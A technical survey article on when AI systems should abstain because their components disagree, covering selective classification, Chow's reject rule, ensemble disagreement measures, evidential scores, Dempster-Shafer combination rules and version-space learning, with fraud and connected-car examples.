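# Abstaining under internal disagreement: when an AI system should decline to act because its parts conflict

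## What internal disagreement is, and what it means to abstain

Many AI systems combine the outputs of several components to reach an answer. A bank may run three fraud models on the same payment and average their scores; a chatbot may draft ten answers to a question and return the most common one. Each of these components is a member, and a set of members that answer the same question is an ensemble. When members' outputs differ on a case, the system can pick one output, average them, or abstain, which means giving no answer or taking no action. Researchers have studied abstention in classifiers since the 1950s, mostly under the names "reject option" and "selective classification", and more recently in language models.

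A system that must approve or block a card payment might have three members that estimate the chance of fraud at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. If the system abstains, it holds the payment and a human analyst reviews it.

### Where members come from, and why they differ

An ensemble of separately trained models needs some source of variety, since identical models would never disagree. The variety can come from the data. Bagged decision trees each learn from a different random resample of the training set, and random forests also restrict each tree to a random part of the input features. With neural networks, according to *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), practitioners commonly build a deep ensemble, in which every member has the same architecture and training procedure and the variety comes from random starting weights and a random order of training examples. *Predictive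 Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, follows the usual practice of using the members' mean as the prediction and their spread as the estimate of uncertainty.

Somewhat surprisingly, chance alone is enough to make networks disagree. Experiments in *Deep Ensembles* (2019) showed that networks with different random starting weights learn different functions, while variants sampled from around a single trained network make similar predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) compared ensembles whose members had different training data with ensembles whose members differed only in their random seed. The two kinds had almost equally good calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. One explanation in that paper is that different starting weights lead networks to rely on different features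 of the same images.

Training several networks takes several times the computation of training one, and some methods that reduce the computation also lose the variety among the networks. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested it with four members on images of handwritten digits. The members' weights almost coincided and their predictions barely differed, whereas separately trained networks of the same design disagreed substantially. Agreement among such similar members is poor evidence that a prediction is correct. The engineering study likewise warns that highly correlated members yield narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Forcing the members to differ more doesn't solve the problem either, at least for large networks. In the experiments of *Pathologies of Predictive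 Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, extra diversity made the individual members so much worse that the ensemble lost accuracy.

Repeated samples from one language model can also serve as members, and they take less computing than other kinds. A language model draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. But all ten come from the same weights, so a flaw in those weights can affect every answer.

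Panels of different language models partly fix that. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested commercial products that answer questions from a customer's own documents, including one sold by the authors' employer, CustomGPT.ai. A panel of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, graded the answers by majority vote and was unanimous 98.9% of the time. Such models differ in developer and training method, but they also have much in common, and each judge belonged to the same model family as one of the systems under test. The paper therefore describes voting across families as a way to mitigate bias and does not call the judges independent.

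The members described so far are all meant to get the same thing right. From here on, "experts" means members that score the possible actions, and their goals may differ. *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities* (Tanwisuth, 2025), a draft theory of when a divided system may act, considers a fixed number of experts that each give every available action a score between 0 and 1. The scores may come from prior beliefs, rules of thumb or plain bias, and the system gets no feedback on which expert was right. One expert might score actions for safety and another for usefulness. They could agree on every fact about a payment and still give "block" very different scores, and no amount of further data about fraud would bring those scores together.

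### Abstaining, and how to measure it

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but adds that it comes in degrees. A model can hedge, offer several views without choosing, or decline and then guess anyway. The survey groups the reasons for abstaining into three kinds: the question has no good answer as posed, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would violate human values such as safety or privacy. Disagreement among an ensemble's members mostly relates to confidence, although an ambiguous question can also cause it.

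When a system abstains, some default always takes effect. In the payment example, the payment is held and a person reviews it. Another bank might let every undecided payment through, in which case abstaining would amount to approving. Abstaining is therefore not necessarily cautious, and how much harm it does depends on the default.

Coverage and selective risk describe how a system that can abstain performs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, pair a classifier with a selection function g, where g(x) is the probability that the system answers on case x. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, or the share of cases the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered cases, calculated as the mean of loss times g, divided by coverage. If a fraud system decides 800 of 1,000 payments itself and gets 40 of those wrong,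 its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The risk excludes the 200 payments sent to the analyst. Because abstentions are excluded, a system that answers only one easy case a year can have a selective risk of zero, so neither number means much without the other.

Error rates with different denominators are easy to mix up. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave partial answers or none to about 9%. If partial answers count as withheld, the model answered about 91% of the questions (its coverage), and about 13% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). The benchmark's "hallucination rate"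 divides the same wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, which on these figures is more than half.

Lower coverage reduces risk if the system withholds the cases it is more likely to get wrong. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product declined 3.3% of questions and was wrong on 2.0% of those it answered, while CustomGPT.ai's declined 11.1% and was wrong on 2.5% of those it answered. The products run on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their policies on abstaining, but the extra refusals did not give CustomGPT.ai's product the lower error rate. In pilot runs, a third of that product's failures were refusals when it had already retrieved the answer.

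*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks all cases correctly by how likely it is to be right. If the ideal system is right on 90% of cases overall, it can answer exactly those 90% and make no mistakes. At 95% coverage, it must also answer some cases it gets wrong, and its selective risk rises to about 5%. Real systems fall short of this ideal, sometimes far short, and the shortfall at a given coverage is called the selective classification gap. A disagreement score, which measures how far the members' outputs differ on a case, is one candidate for ranking the cases.

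### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 give the standard rule for when a system should abstain if it knows the probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one, and 0.2 for abstaining. If the most likely option has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. This is no worse than abstaining when p is at least 0.8, so the system should answer only then.

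For any other abstention cost c, the threshold is 1 − c. The version in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) keeps c below 0.5. With two options, a system would never abstain if c were above 0.5, because the likelier option always has a probability of at least 0.5, so guessing it has an expected cost of at most 0.5.

Applied to each member's estimate on its own, with a cost of 1 for a mistake in either direction, the rule gives:

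| Estimated chance of fraud | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Cost of holding | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Block |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Approve |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Hold |

Following the same sound rule, one member would block the payment, one would approve it and one would hold it. The plain average of their probabilities is 0.5, so a system that decides on the average holds the payment. But Chow's rule takes a single probability as input and doesn't specify how to get one from three members.

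Real costs are seldom this even. Approving a fraud may lose the whole sum, while blocking an honest customer loses some goodwill. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general rule, which is to find the action with the lowest expected loss and abstain if even that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. They also address the common complaint that nobody can set that cost. A bank could instead fix the highest selective risk it will accept and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage (because it has only so many analysts) and minimise the risk. The paper proves that in all three problems, the best strategy is to act when the expected loss is below some threshold and abstain when it is above. The strategies differ only in the threshold and in how the system treats cases that fall exactly on it.

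*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes grading language models with the same arithmetic. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives 3.) Do Rosario and colleagues used a penalty of 4, which again puts the threshold at 0.8. On their scale, as on the earlier one with that threshold, abstaining instead of answering correctly loses a fifth of what a wrong answer loses. They did not tell the products about the penalty, so the scores reflect how the products behave as sold.

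All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. Estimates always contain some error, and when one member estimates a probability at 0.9 and another estimates the same probability at 0.1, at least one of them is far from correct.

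### Ambiguous cases and novel ones

In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of abstention, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, according to why a case is risky to decide.

An ambiguous case lies in a region, typically between two classes, where the model cannot learn the right relation between inputs and answer. For example, if half of all first-time foreign purchases from a new phone are fraudulent, and nothing in the recorded data separates them from the legitimate ones, more such examples will only confirm the 50% rate. An extra input, such as the delivery address, might distinguish the two. Ambiguity can also arise when the model is too simple for the pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved boundary. More data will not help in that case either.

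A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. Novel cases arise because fraud patterns change, sensors break, attackers design inputs to mislead, and no training set covers everything. For example, a payment made by a software agent on a customer's behalf would be novel to models trained only on purchases by people. The models would still return a number, possibly with high confidence.

Hendrickx and colleagues report that ensemble methods usually treat strong disagreement among the members as a sign of ambiguity. It is less clear whether disagreement also shows that an input is novel. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't compare an input with the training inputs, so it identifies unfamiliar cases only if the members happen to respond differently to them, which has to be checked each time.

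Measuring the distance from the training data is more direct, but a model that abstained on everything new would abstain too often, since nearly every case is new in some respect when a model moves from one hospital to another. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that answers on new kinds of data as long as an unfamiliarity score stays under a threshold, set so that 95% of the training data would pass. In one illustration, a classifier trained on paintings, photographs and sketches was tested on cartoons. It got nine out of nine right among the cartoons with the lowest unfamiliarity scores and two out of nine among those with the highest. Across the wider tests, accuracy generally fell as the score rose, though in some domains the scores were too weak to give a good trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases answered.

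### Three routes to the same held payment

Suppose the analyst opens the review queue and finds the payment with its average score of 0.5. That entry could have come about in at least three ways.

The members may disagree because some evidence never reached them. For example, the shop's system may have failed to send the delivery address, and the members handled the gap in different ways. Models do not reliably abstain when evidence is missing. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had a language model remove the key details from medical exam questions, and found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain. Adding "abstain" to the list of options raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Do Rosario and colleagues took 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents they supplied, and asked each one three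 times. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 times and was right 33 times, presumably drawing on what its underlying model had learned in training.

The evidence can also reach a member and then be lost in the summary, which is the compressed form of the members' outputs on which the system decides. Here the summary is the average. The member at 0.9 had a password change from an hour earlier among its inputs, but it output only a single number, which was averaged with the others. The analyst has no way of knowing that the password change played a part.

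The members can also disagree when no information is missing. Suppose all three had the address, the password change and the ten years of clean account history, and the system kept everything they produced. Their scores could still be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, because one gives most weight to the password change and another to the clean history, and nobody has settled how much each should count.

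## How disagreement is measured, and what an average hides

The held payment's average of 0.5 came from members that returned 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. If all three had returned 0.5, the average would have been the same, and Chow's rule would still have held the payment. Keeping a disagreement score alongside the average distinguishes these cases. Different scores use the members' labels, probabilities or repeated samples.

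### Vote split and variance

The vote split is the share of members that did not choose the most common answer. If seven of ten sampled answers are "fraud" and three are "legitimate", the vote split is 30%. It can be calculated from labels alone, so it works even with a commercial model that doesn't output probabilities. But it doesn't measure how confident each member is. Three members that put the probability of fraud at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 split two to one, and so do three that put it at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01.

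Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, takes the strength of disagreement into account. It is about 0.107 for estimates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and zero for three estimates of 0.5. It suits members that predict a quantity, such as the money at risk. For probabilities near 0 or 1, it can understate disagreement. Two members at 0.50 and 0.52 have the same variance as two at 0.001 and 0.021, although in the second pair one member's estimate of the chance of fraud is 21 times the other's.

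### Splitting the entropy of an average

Jensen-Shannon disagreement is more sensitive when probabilities are near 0 or 1. It builds on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the probability of fraud is p, the entropy is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at ln 2 (about 0.693), when p is 0.5. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

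Let p_m(y) be the probability that member m gives to option y, and let p̄(y) be the average over all M members. The disagreement D is the members' average divergence from p̄:

D = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln [p_m(y) / p̄(y)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so D splits into two sums:

D = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln p_m(y) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) ln p̄(y)

The first sum is the members' average entropy, A, with a minus sign. In the second, ln p̄(y) is the same for every member, so averaging over the members simply turns p_m(y) into p̄(y). What remains, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Therefore D = H(p̄) − A, or

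H(p̄) = A + D

The entropy of the average equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. For the two payments this gives, in nats:

| Members' estimates | Average estimate | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |

In the second row, the members at 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of 0.325 and the member at 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, so the average entropy is 0.448. A system that stores only the average prediction, 0.5, can still calculate that prediction's entropy of 0.693, but not how much of it came from disagreement.

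When the estimates lie close together, D is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), so the same variance gives a larger D when p̄ is near 0 or 1. D for the pair 0.001 and 0.021 is nearly thirty times as large as for the pair 0.50 and 0.52.

Researchers often treat A as ambiguity in the case itself and D as the models' lack of knowledge. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) are more cautious in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, a study of how to order a review queue for video-forgery detectors. They do not claim that D is a calibrated probability of error. In their simulations, ranking cases by D put fewer errors at the front of the queue than ranking them by the entropy of the average.

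The way a system averages its members' outputs can change its decision. If three members give a payment log-odds of fraud of 3, 3 and −7, the corresponding probabilities are about 95%, 95% and 0.1%. The average probability is 64%, so a system that averages probabilities would classify the payment as fraud. The average of the log-odds is slightly negative and corresponds to 42%, so a system that averages log-odds would classify it as legitimate.

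### When the members give only labels

When the members give labels without probabilities, each label enters the identity as a certain estimate, so A is zero and all the entropy counts as disagreement. Suppose three members all put the chance of fraud at 0.5, and each draws its label at random. They will split two to one in three cases out of four, even though their estimates are identical.

One remedy is to ask each member several times. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation*, asked a language model each yes-or-no question ten times and took the share of "yes" answers as its probability. They compared models using a variant of Jensen-Shannon disagreement. But ten samples give only a rough estimate, so three models with the same true probability of 0.5 would show an average disagreement of about 0.03 nats by chance.

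A weak member can also dominate the disagreement score, because if it is mostly wrong, its disagreement with the others mainly reflects its own errors. Kruse and colleagues used disagreement to choose which models' answers to average, and tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%. One version of the method reached 72% when it chose from the two best models but only 51% when it chose from all four.

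### Grouping free text by meaning

None of these scores works directly on free text, because two answers can mean the same thing but share few words. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot why the bank held a payment, and the system samples ten answers, each worded differently. The entropy over the wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers, even if all ten give the same reason.

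Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. A language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If six of ten answers give a missing address as the cause, three an expired card and one a spending limit, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy over them is 0.90 nats. If all ten give the missing address, the entropy is zero.

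The method needs only samples and a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement can be wrong. "The address was missing" and "the shop sent incomplete details" might count as one answer or two, and long answers may agree on four claims and conflict on a fifth. A high score doesn't always indicate an error, since a customer with two held payments may get two different reasons that are both correct. Because all ten samples come from one model, the score also doesn't separate ambiguity in the question from the model's lack of knowledge.

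### Too little evidence, or evidence on both sides

A single network's estimate of 0.5 may rest on plenty of evidence that points both ways or on almost none, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. Evidential networks are designed to distinguish these cases by outputting an amount of evidence for each class instead of just a probability. Two scores summarise this evidence. Vacuity is high when there is little evidence, and dissonance is high when the evidence conflicts.

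*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for vacuity and dissonance. With K classes, S is the total evidence plus K, and vacuity is K/S. The belief in a class is its evidence divided by S. Dissonance compares the beliefs in pairs and is largest when they are large and equal. With two classes, it is twice the smaller belief.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) illustrates the scores with three pairs of counts, which already include the added 1s. The formulas give:

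| Counts for legitimate and fraud | Chance of fraud | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Early experiments suggested that dissonance is better at detecting misclassified inputs, and vacuity at detecting unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues tested networks that classify linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. On one citation dataset, dissonance detected misclassified papers with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 71% for vacuity. At detecting papers from categories missing from the training data, vacuity scored 88% and dissonance 76%. *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also found vacuity much better at detecting unfamiliar data, in a network that learned its classes in stages.

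The advantage of vacuity depended heavily on training. Zhao and colleagues added a step that raises vacuity for items far from any labelled example. With plain evidential training, dissonance outperformed vacuity on both of their Amazon product datasets. On one, dissonance detected unfamiliar items with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 63% for vacuity.

Later work cast doubt on whether vacuity measures a lack of evidence. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved that a wide class of evidential methods train the network towards a target that does not depend on the number of training examples. In the usual version, the designer fixes the total evidence at that target. A fraud network would therefore have the same target vacuity on familiar payments whether it was trained on a thousand payments or a billion.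 Shen and colleagues conclude that such networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

Even as a detector of unfamiliar questions, vacuity has looked better than it is. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, re-ran a published test of whether a language model trained on four-option science questions could recognise questions from other datasets. The released code treated two of those datasets as having five options, although more than 99% of their questions have four. Since vacuity is K/S, the extra option increased K and raised the scores of the unfamiliar questions. With the correct number of options, the AUROC on one set of school science questions fell from 86% to 55%, close to guessing. On mathematics questions, which differ far more from the training data, the AUROC was still 92%.

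Researchers still use dissonance and vacuity together. *EVINET* (2025), a system for classifying linked items, uses dissonance to find misclassifications and vacuity to find unfamiliar inputs. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) maps which parts of an image lack evidence and which contain conflicting evidence. For one brain scan it reports a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37, which add up to 1.08. Under Zhao and colleagues' formulas the sum can never exceed 1, so scores with the same names are evidently not always on the same scale.

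### Zadeh's two doctors

Conflict can also disappear when a system combines its sources. The standard example comes from Lotfi Zadeh's criticism of one rule in Dempster-Shafer theory. In that theory, a source can put part of its weight, called mass, on a set of options without dividing it among them. Mass on the set of all options represents ignorance.

*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) retells an example in which two doctors examine the same patient. One gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their diagnoses is 0.686 nats, almost the maximum of 0.693 for two distributions.

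Dempster's rule multiplies the doctors' masses pair by pair. The pair in which both name a tumour has a product of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. All the other pairs name two different illnesses, and their products add up to 0.9999, which is the conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 to make the total 1 again. The tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely, ends up with a probability of 1.

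Ron Yager's 1987 rule does the same multiplication but assigns the conflicting belief to "don't know". The tumour keeps its 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 counts as ignorance. A system that abstains when ignorance is high would abstain here, but not under Dempster's rule, which makes the tumour diagnosis certain.

Dempster's rule does have a defence. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are completely reliable, meningitis and concussion are impossible and only the tumour is left. Sentz and Ferson accept that this kind of rule is appropriate when all the sources are reliable. The result is very sensitive to that assumption, however. The last row of this table moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "don't know" before applying Dempster's rule:

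| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Dempster's rule after a 10% discount | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

With Yager's rule, though, the result can depend on the order in which the system combines the sources. Suppose a third doctor shares the first one's opinion. If the system first combines the two doctors who disagree, almost everything becomes "don't know", and adding the third doctor then gives meningitis 0.99. If it combines the two who agree first and adds the concussion doctor last, "don't know" gets 0.98. Sentz and Ferson describe Yager's own remedy, which is to multiply all the sources together and move the conflict to "don't know" only at the end.

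*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) compared the two rules inside image classifiers, using 10,000 small photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people. On the 10% of images that people disagreed about most, average ignorance was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. Yet both rules ranked the images by human disagreement about equally well. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot for a system that abstains above a fixed level of ignorance, but little for one that sends its highest-scoring cases to review. Dempster's rule was better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 91% against 86%, but training with it required a numerical safeguard against extreme conflict.

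When Yager's rule combines two sources, it adds the conflict between them to the mass that both had left on "don't know", and counts the total as ignorance. If a system reports only that total, readers can't tell how much of it comes from conflicting evidence and how much from missing evidence.

### A car that waits for more reports

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies Yager's rule to connected cars that warn each other of hazards. Some warnings are false because attackers invent hazards or hide real ones. A car approaching a reported hazard has to decide whether to take another route before it can check the report itself.

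The car gives each report a weight between 0 and 1 by multiplying the sender's trust score, the sender's closeness to the hazard and the report's freshness. If a report has a weight of 0.6, the car assigns 0.6 of the report's mass to what was reported and 0.4 to "don't know". The car then combines the reports with Yager's rule and calculates the margin, which is the mass for "hazard" minus the mass for "no hazard". If the margin is at least 0.10 in either direction, the car decides. Otherwise it waits and recalculates every second.

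For example, a report of a hazard with weight 0.6 and a denial with weight 0.55 leave 0.27 on "hazard", 0.22 on "no hazard" and 0.51 on "don't know". The margin between "hazard" and "no hazard" is 0.05, so the car waits. A single hazard report of weight 0.05 gives the same margin, so the car waits then too. The margin does not distinguish conflicting reports from scarce ones, but here the car waits in both cases because more reports may arrive as it gets closer.

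The simulations covered 14 kinds of attack, with attackers making up 10% to 40% of the cars. Among encounters in which a car had received at least one report, it decided wrongly in 5.1% and was still unsure at the end in 5.7%. In the terms used for selective classifiers, its coverage (the share of encounters in which it decided) was about 94%, and its selective risk (the share of those decisions that were wrong) was about 5.4%. Two published systems that always decide were wrong in 16.2% and 10.6% of such encounters.

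Those error rates leave out what happens when a car stays unsure. When unsure cars kept to their route, the cars overall failed to avoid 14.2% of real hazards, slightly more than the 13.5% for the better of the two rival systems. When unsure cars instead acted on whichever side had more mass, the figure fell to 10.0%, and cars also made unnecessary detours less often than with either rival.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut also tested the same combination of reports with the threshold set to zero, so a car decided as soon as it had a report. When unsure cars acted on their best guess, the version that waited missed fewer hazards and made fewer needless detours under every attack tested. The benefit came from waiting for more reports before deciding, not from refusing to decide.

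A plain vote split did worse on most measures. Cars that counted every report equally were unsure in 1.4% of encounters, against 5.5% for cars that weighted the reports. They missed slightly fewer real hazards, 8.8% against 9.5%, but took an unnecessary detour in 13.3% of the cases without a hazard, against 8.0%. Attackers can also exploit the weights. A car that fakes its position can make its false report appear to come from right beside the hazard, and under some of these attacks the weighted system missed more hazards than a rival system that ignores position.

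## Acting only when every plausible hypothesis agrees

A system that abstains when its disagreement score is too high needs a cut-off. The strictest cut-off is zero, where the system abstains if even one member dissents. Members can still agree on a wrong answer, but a unanimous answer is guaranteed to be correct if the members include every hypothesis (every candidate rule for turning inputs into answers) that fits the data so far, and one of those hypotheses is true.

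Suppose a bank gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1 and assumes that payments are fraudulent if they score at or above some unknown threshold and legitimate otherwise. The bank has investigated two payments and found that the one at 0.3 was legitimate and the one at 0.7 was fraudulent, so the threshold is above 0.3 and no higher than 0.7. Under every threshold in that range, a payment at 0.2 is legitimate and a payment at 0.8 is fraudulent, so the system can decide both without risk of error. At 0.5, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 give different answers, so the system abstains. If an analyst then finds that the payment at 0.5 was legitimate, the system only needs to abstain on scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

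### The consistent selective strategy

The version space is the set of hypotheses that classify every training example correctly. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a rule they call the consistent selective strategy, which answers where the whole version space agrees and abstains everywhere else. If the true hypothesis is in the class the learner started with, it fits every example and so belongs to the version space. Any unanimous answer is therefore correct, and the selective risk, which is the error rate on the inputs the rule answers, is zero.

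They also proved that no other rule with this guarantee answers more cases, because a rule that can never err must abstain whenever consistent hypotheses disagree. Suppose a rule answers "fraud" on a case that one consistent hypothesis classifies as fraud and another as legitimate. The second hypothesis also fits all the data, so it could be the true one, and then the rule would be wrong.

How much the strategy answers depends on the number of hypotheses, |F|, and the number of random training examples, m. With probability at least 1 − δ,

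coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, coverage is at least 99.3%. With a million hypotheses, the formula guarantees no coverage until there are about 693,000 examples. For a learner that always answers, the error bound grows only with the natural logarithm of |F|, which is about 14 for a million hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the abstaining learner's steeper dependence on |F| is unavoidable in the worst case.

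When there are infinitely many hypotheses, the strategy may answer most cases or none. Two labels settled most of the bank's range, even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds. With straight lines in a plane, the strategy may never answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with two arcs that bulge towards each other, with all the positive cases on one arc and all the negative cases on the other. However many points have labels, a line can pass between the arcs and cut off the small piece of arc between two labelled neighbours. For any new point, some line consistent with the labels therefore misclassifies it, so coverage is zero for every finite training set.

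That arrangement is contrived. If the data come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, the guaranteed coverage of linear classifiers does approach 100%, although the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of input features. The strategy also takes little computation for linear classifiers. The system adds the new case to the training set, first as a positive and then as a negative, and abstains if a line can still separate the two classes both times.

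### Counting abstentions one at a time

Coverage assumes that cases arrive at random, but an agent's own actions affect which cases it meets, and attackers choose the cases they present. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a learning model for such settings, known as KWIK. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from a known class and then picks the inputs one by one. For each input, the learner either answers or replies "I don't know", and it sees the correct output only after an "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the chance of failure below δ and the total number of abstentions under a fixed bound.

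For a finite class H without noise, the consistent selective strategy abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, and the correct output then eliminates at least one of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too, and the owner doesn't know who either of them is. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, even though more than a million different groups could turn up.

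The method abstains more often when observations are noisy, because a single observation no longer eliminates a hypothesis. It abstains 738 times to estimate the bias of a coin to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

An "I don't know" can also be a reason to explore. In another of their examples, an agent has walked only the middle of three routes, which costs 13. A plausible fit to its data puts the other two at 14, so an agent that trusted the fit would stay on the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12. A KWIK learner detects that the data do not determine the cost of one stretch of the top route, so the agent tries that route.

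A learner that may never make a mistake can have to abstain very often. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 accounts is fraudulent. The learner has to abstain on each new account until the fraudulent one appears, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions. If it were allowed one mistake, it could answer "legitimate" every time until it was wrong, and it would then know which account is fraudulent. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that for any finite hypothesis class H, allowing a single mistake cuts the bound from |H| − 1 abstentions to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 999,999 to about 1,414.

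In a slightly weaker version of their method, the learner goes with the majority of the remaining hypotheses if fewer than √|H| of them dissent, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such abstentions. A mistake leaves only the dissenters, who number fewer than √|H|, and the learner can then go back to requiring unanimity.

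### The disagreement coefficient

How often a unanimity rule abstains depends less on the number of hypotheses than on whether nearly identical hypotheses disagree on the same cases or on cases spread across the whole range. The disagreement coefficient, introduced by Steve Hanneke, measures this. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) define it in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*. For a hypothesis f, they consider the group of all hypotheses that differ from f on at most a share r of cases. They then divide the share of cases on which at least two hypotheses in this group disagree by r. The coefficient, θ, is the largest value of this ratio over all choices of f and all r above some minimum.

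For thresholds on evenly spread scores, θ is 2. The thresholds that differ from 0.5 on at most 1% of payments lie between 0.49 and 0.51, so they disagree only within that band, which holds 2% of payments.

Now suppose a bank has 1,000 equally busy merchants and each hypothesis names exactly one of them as fraudulent. Any two hypotheses differ on two merchants, or 0.2% of payments. But every merchant is fraudulent under one hypothesis and legitimate under the rest, so the hypotheses together disagree on all payments. The coefficient is 1 divided by 0.002, or 500.

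If all the surviving hypotheses lie within a distance r of the true one, a unanimity rule abstains on at most a fraction θ × r of cases, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Without noise, r shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, so when θ is small the abstention rate shrinks about as fast. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also proved a converse, that if some rule reliably matches the best hypothesis wherever it answers and its abstention rate falls this fast, then θ grows at most like a power of log(1/r).

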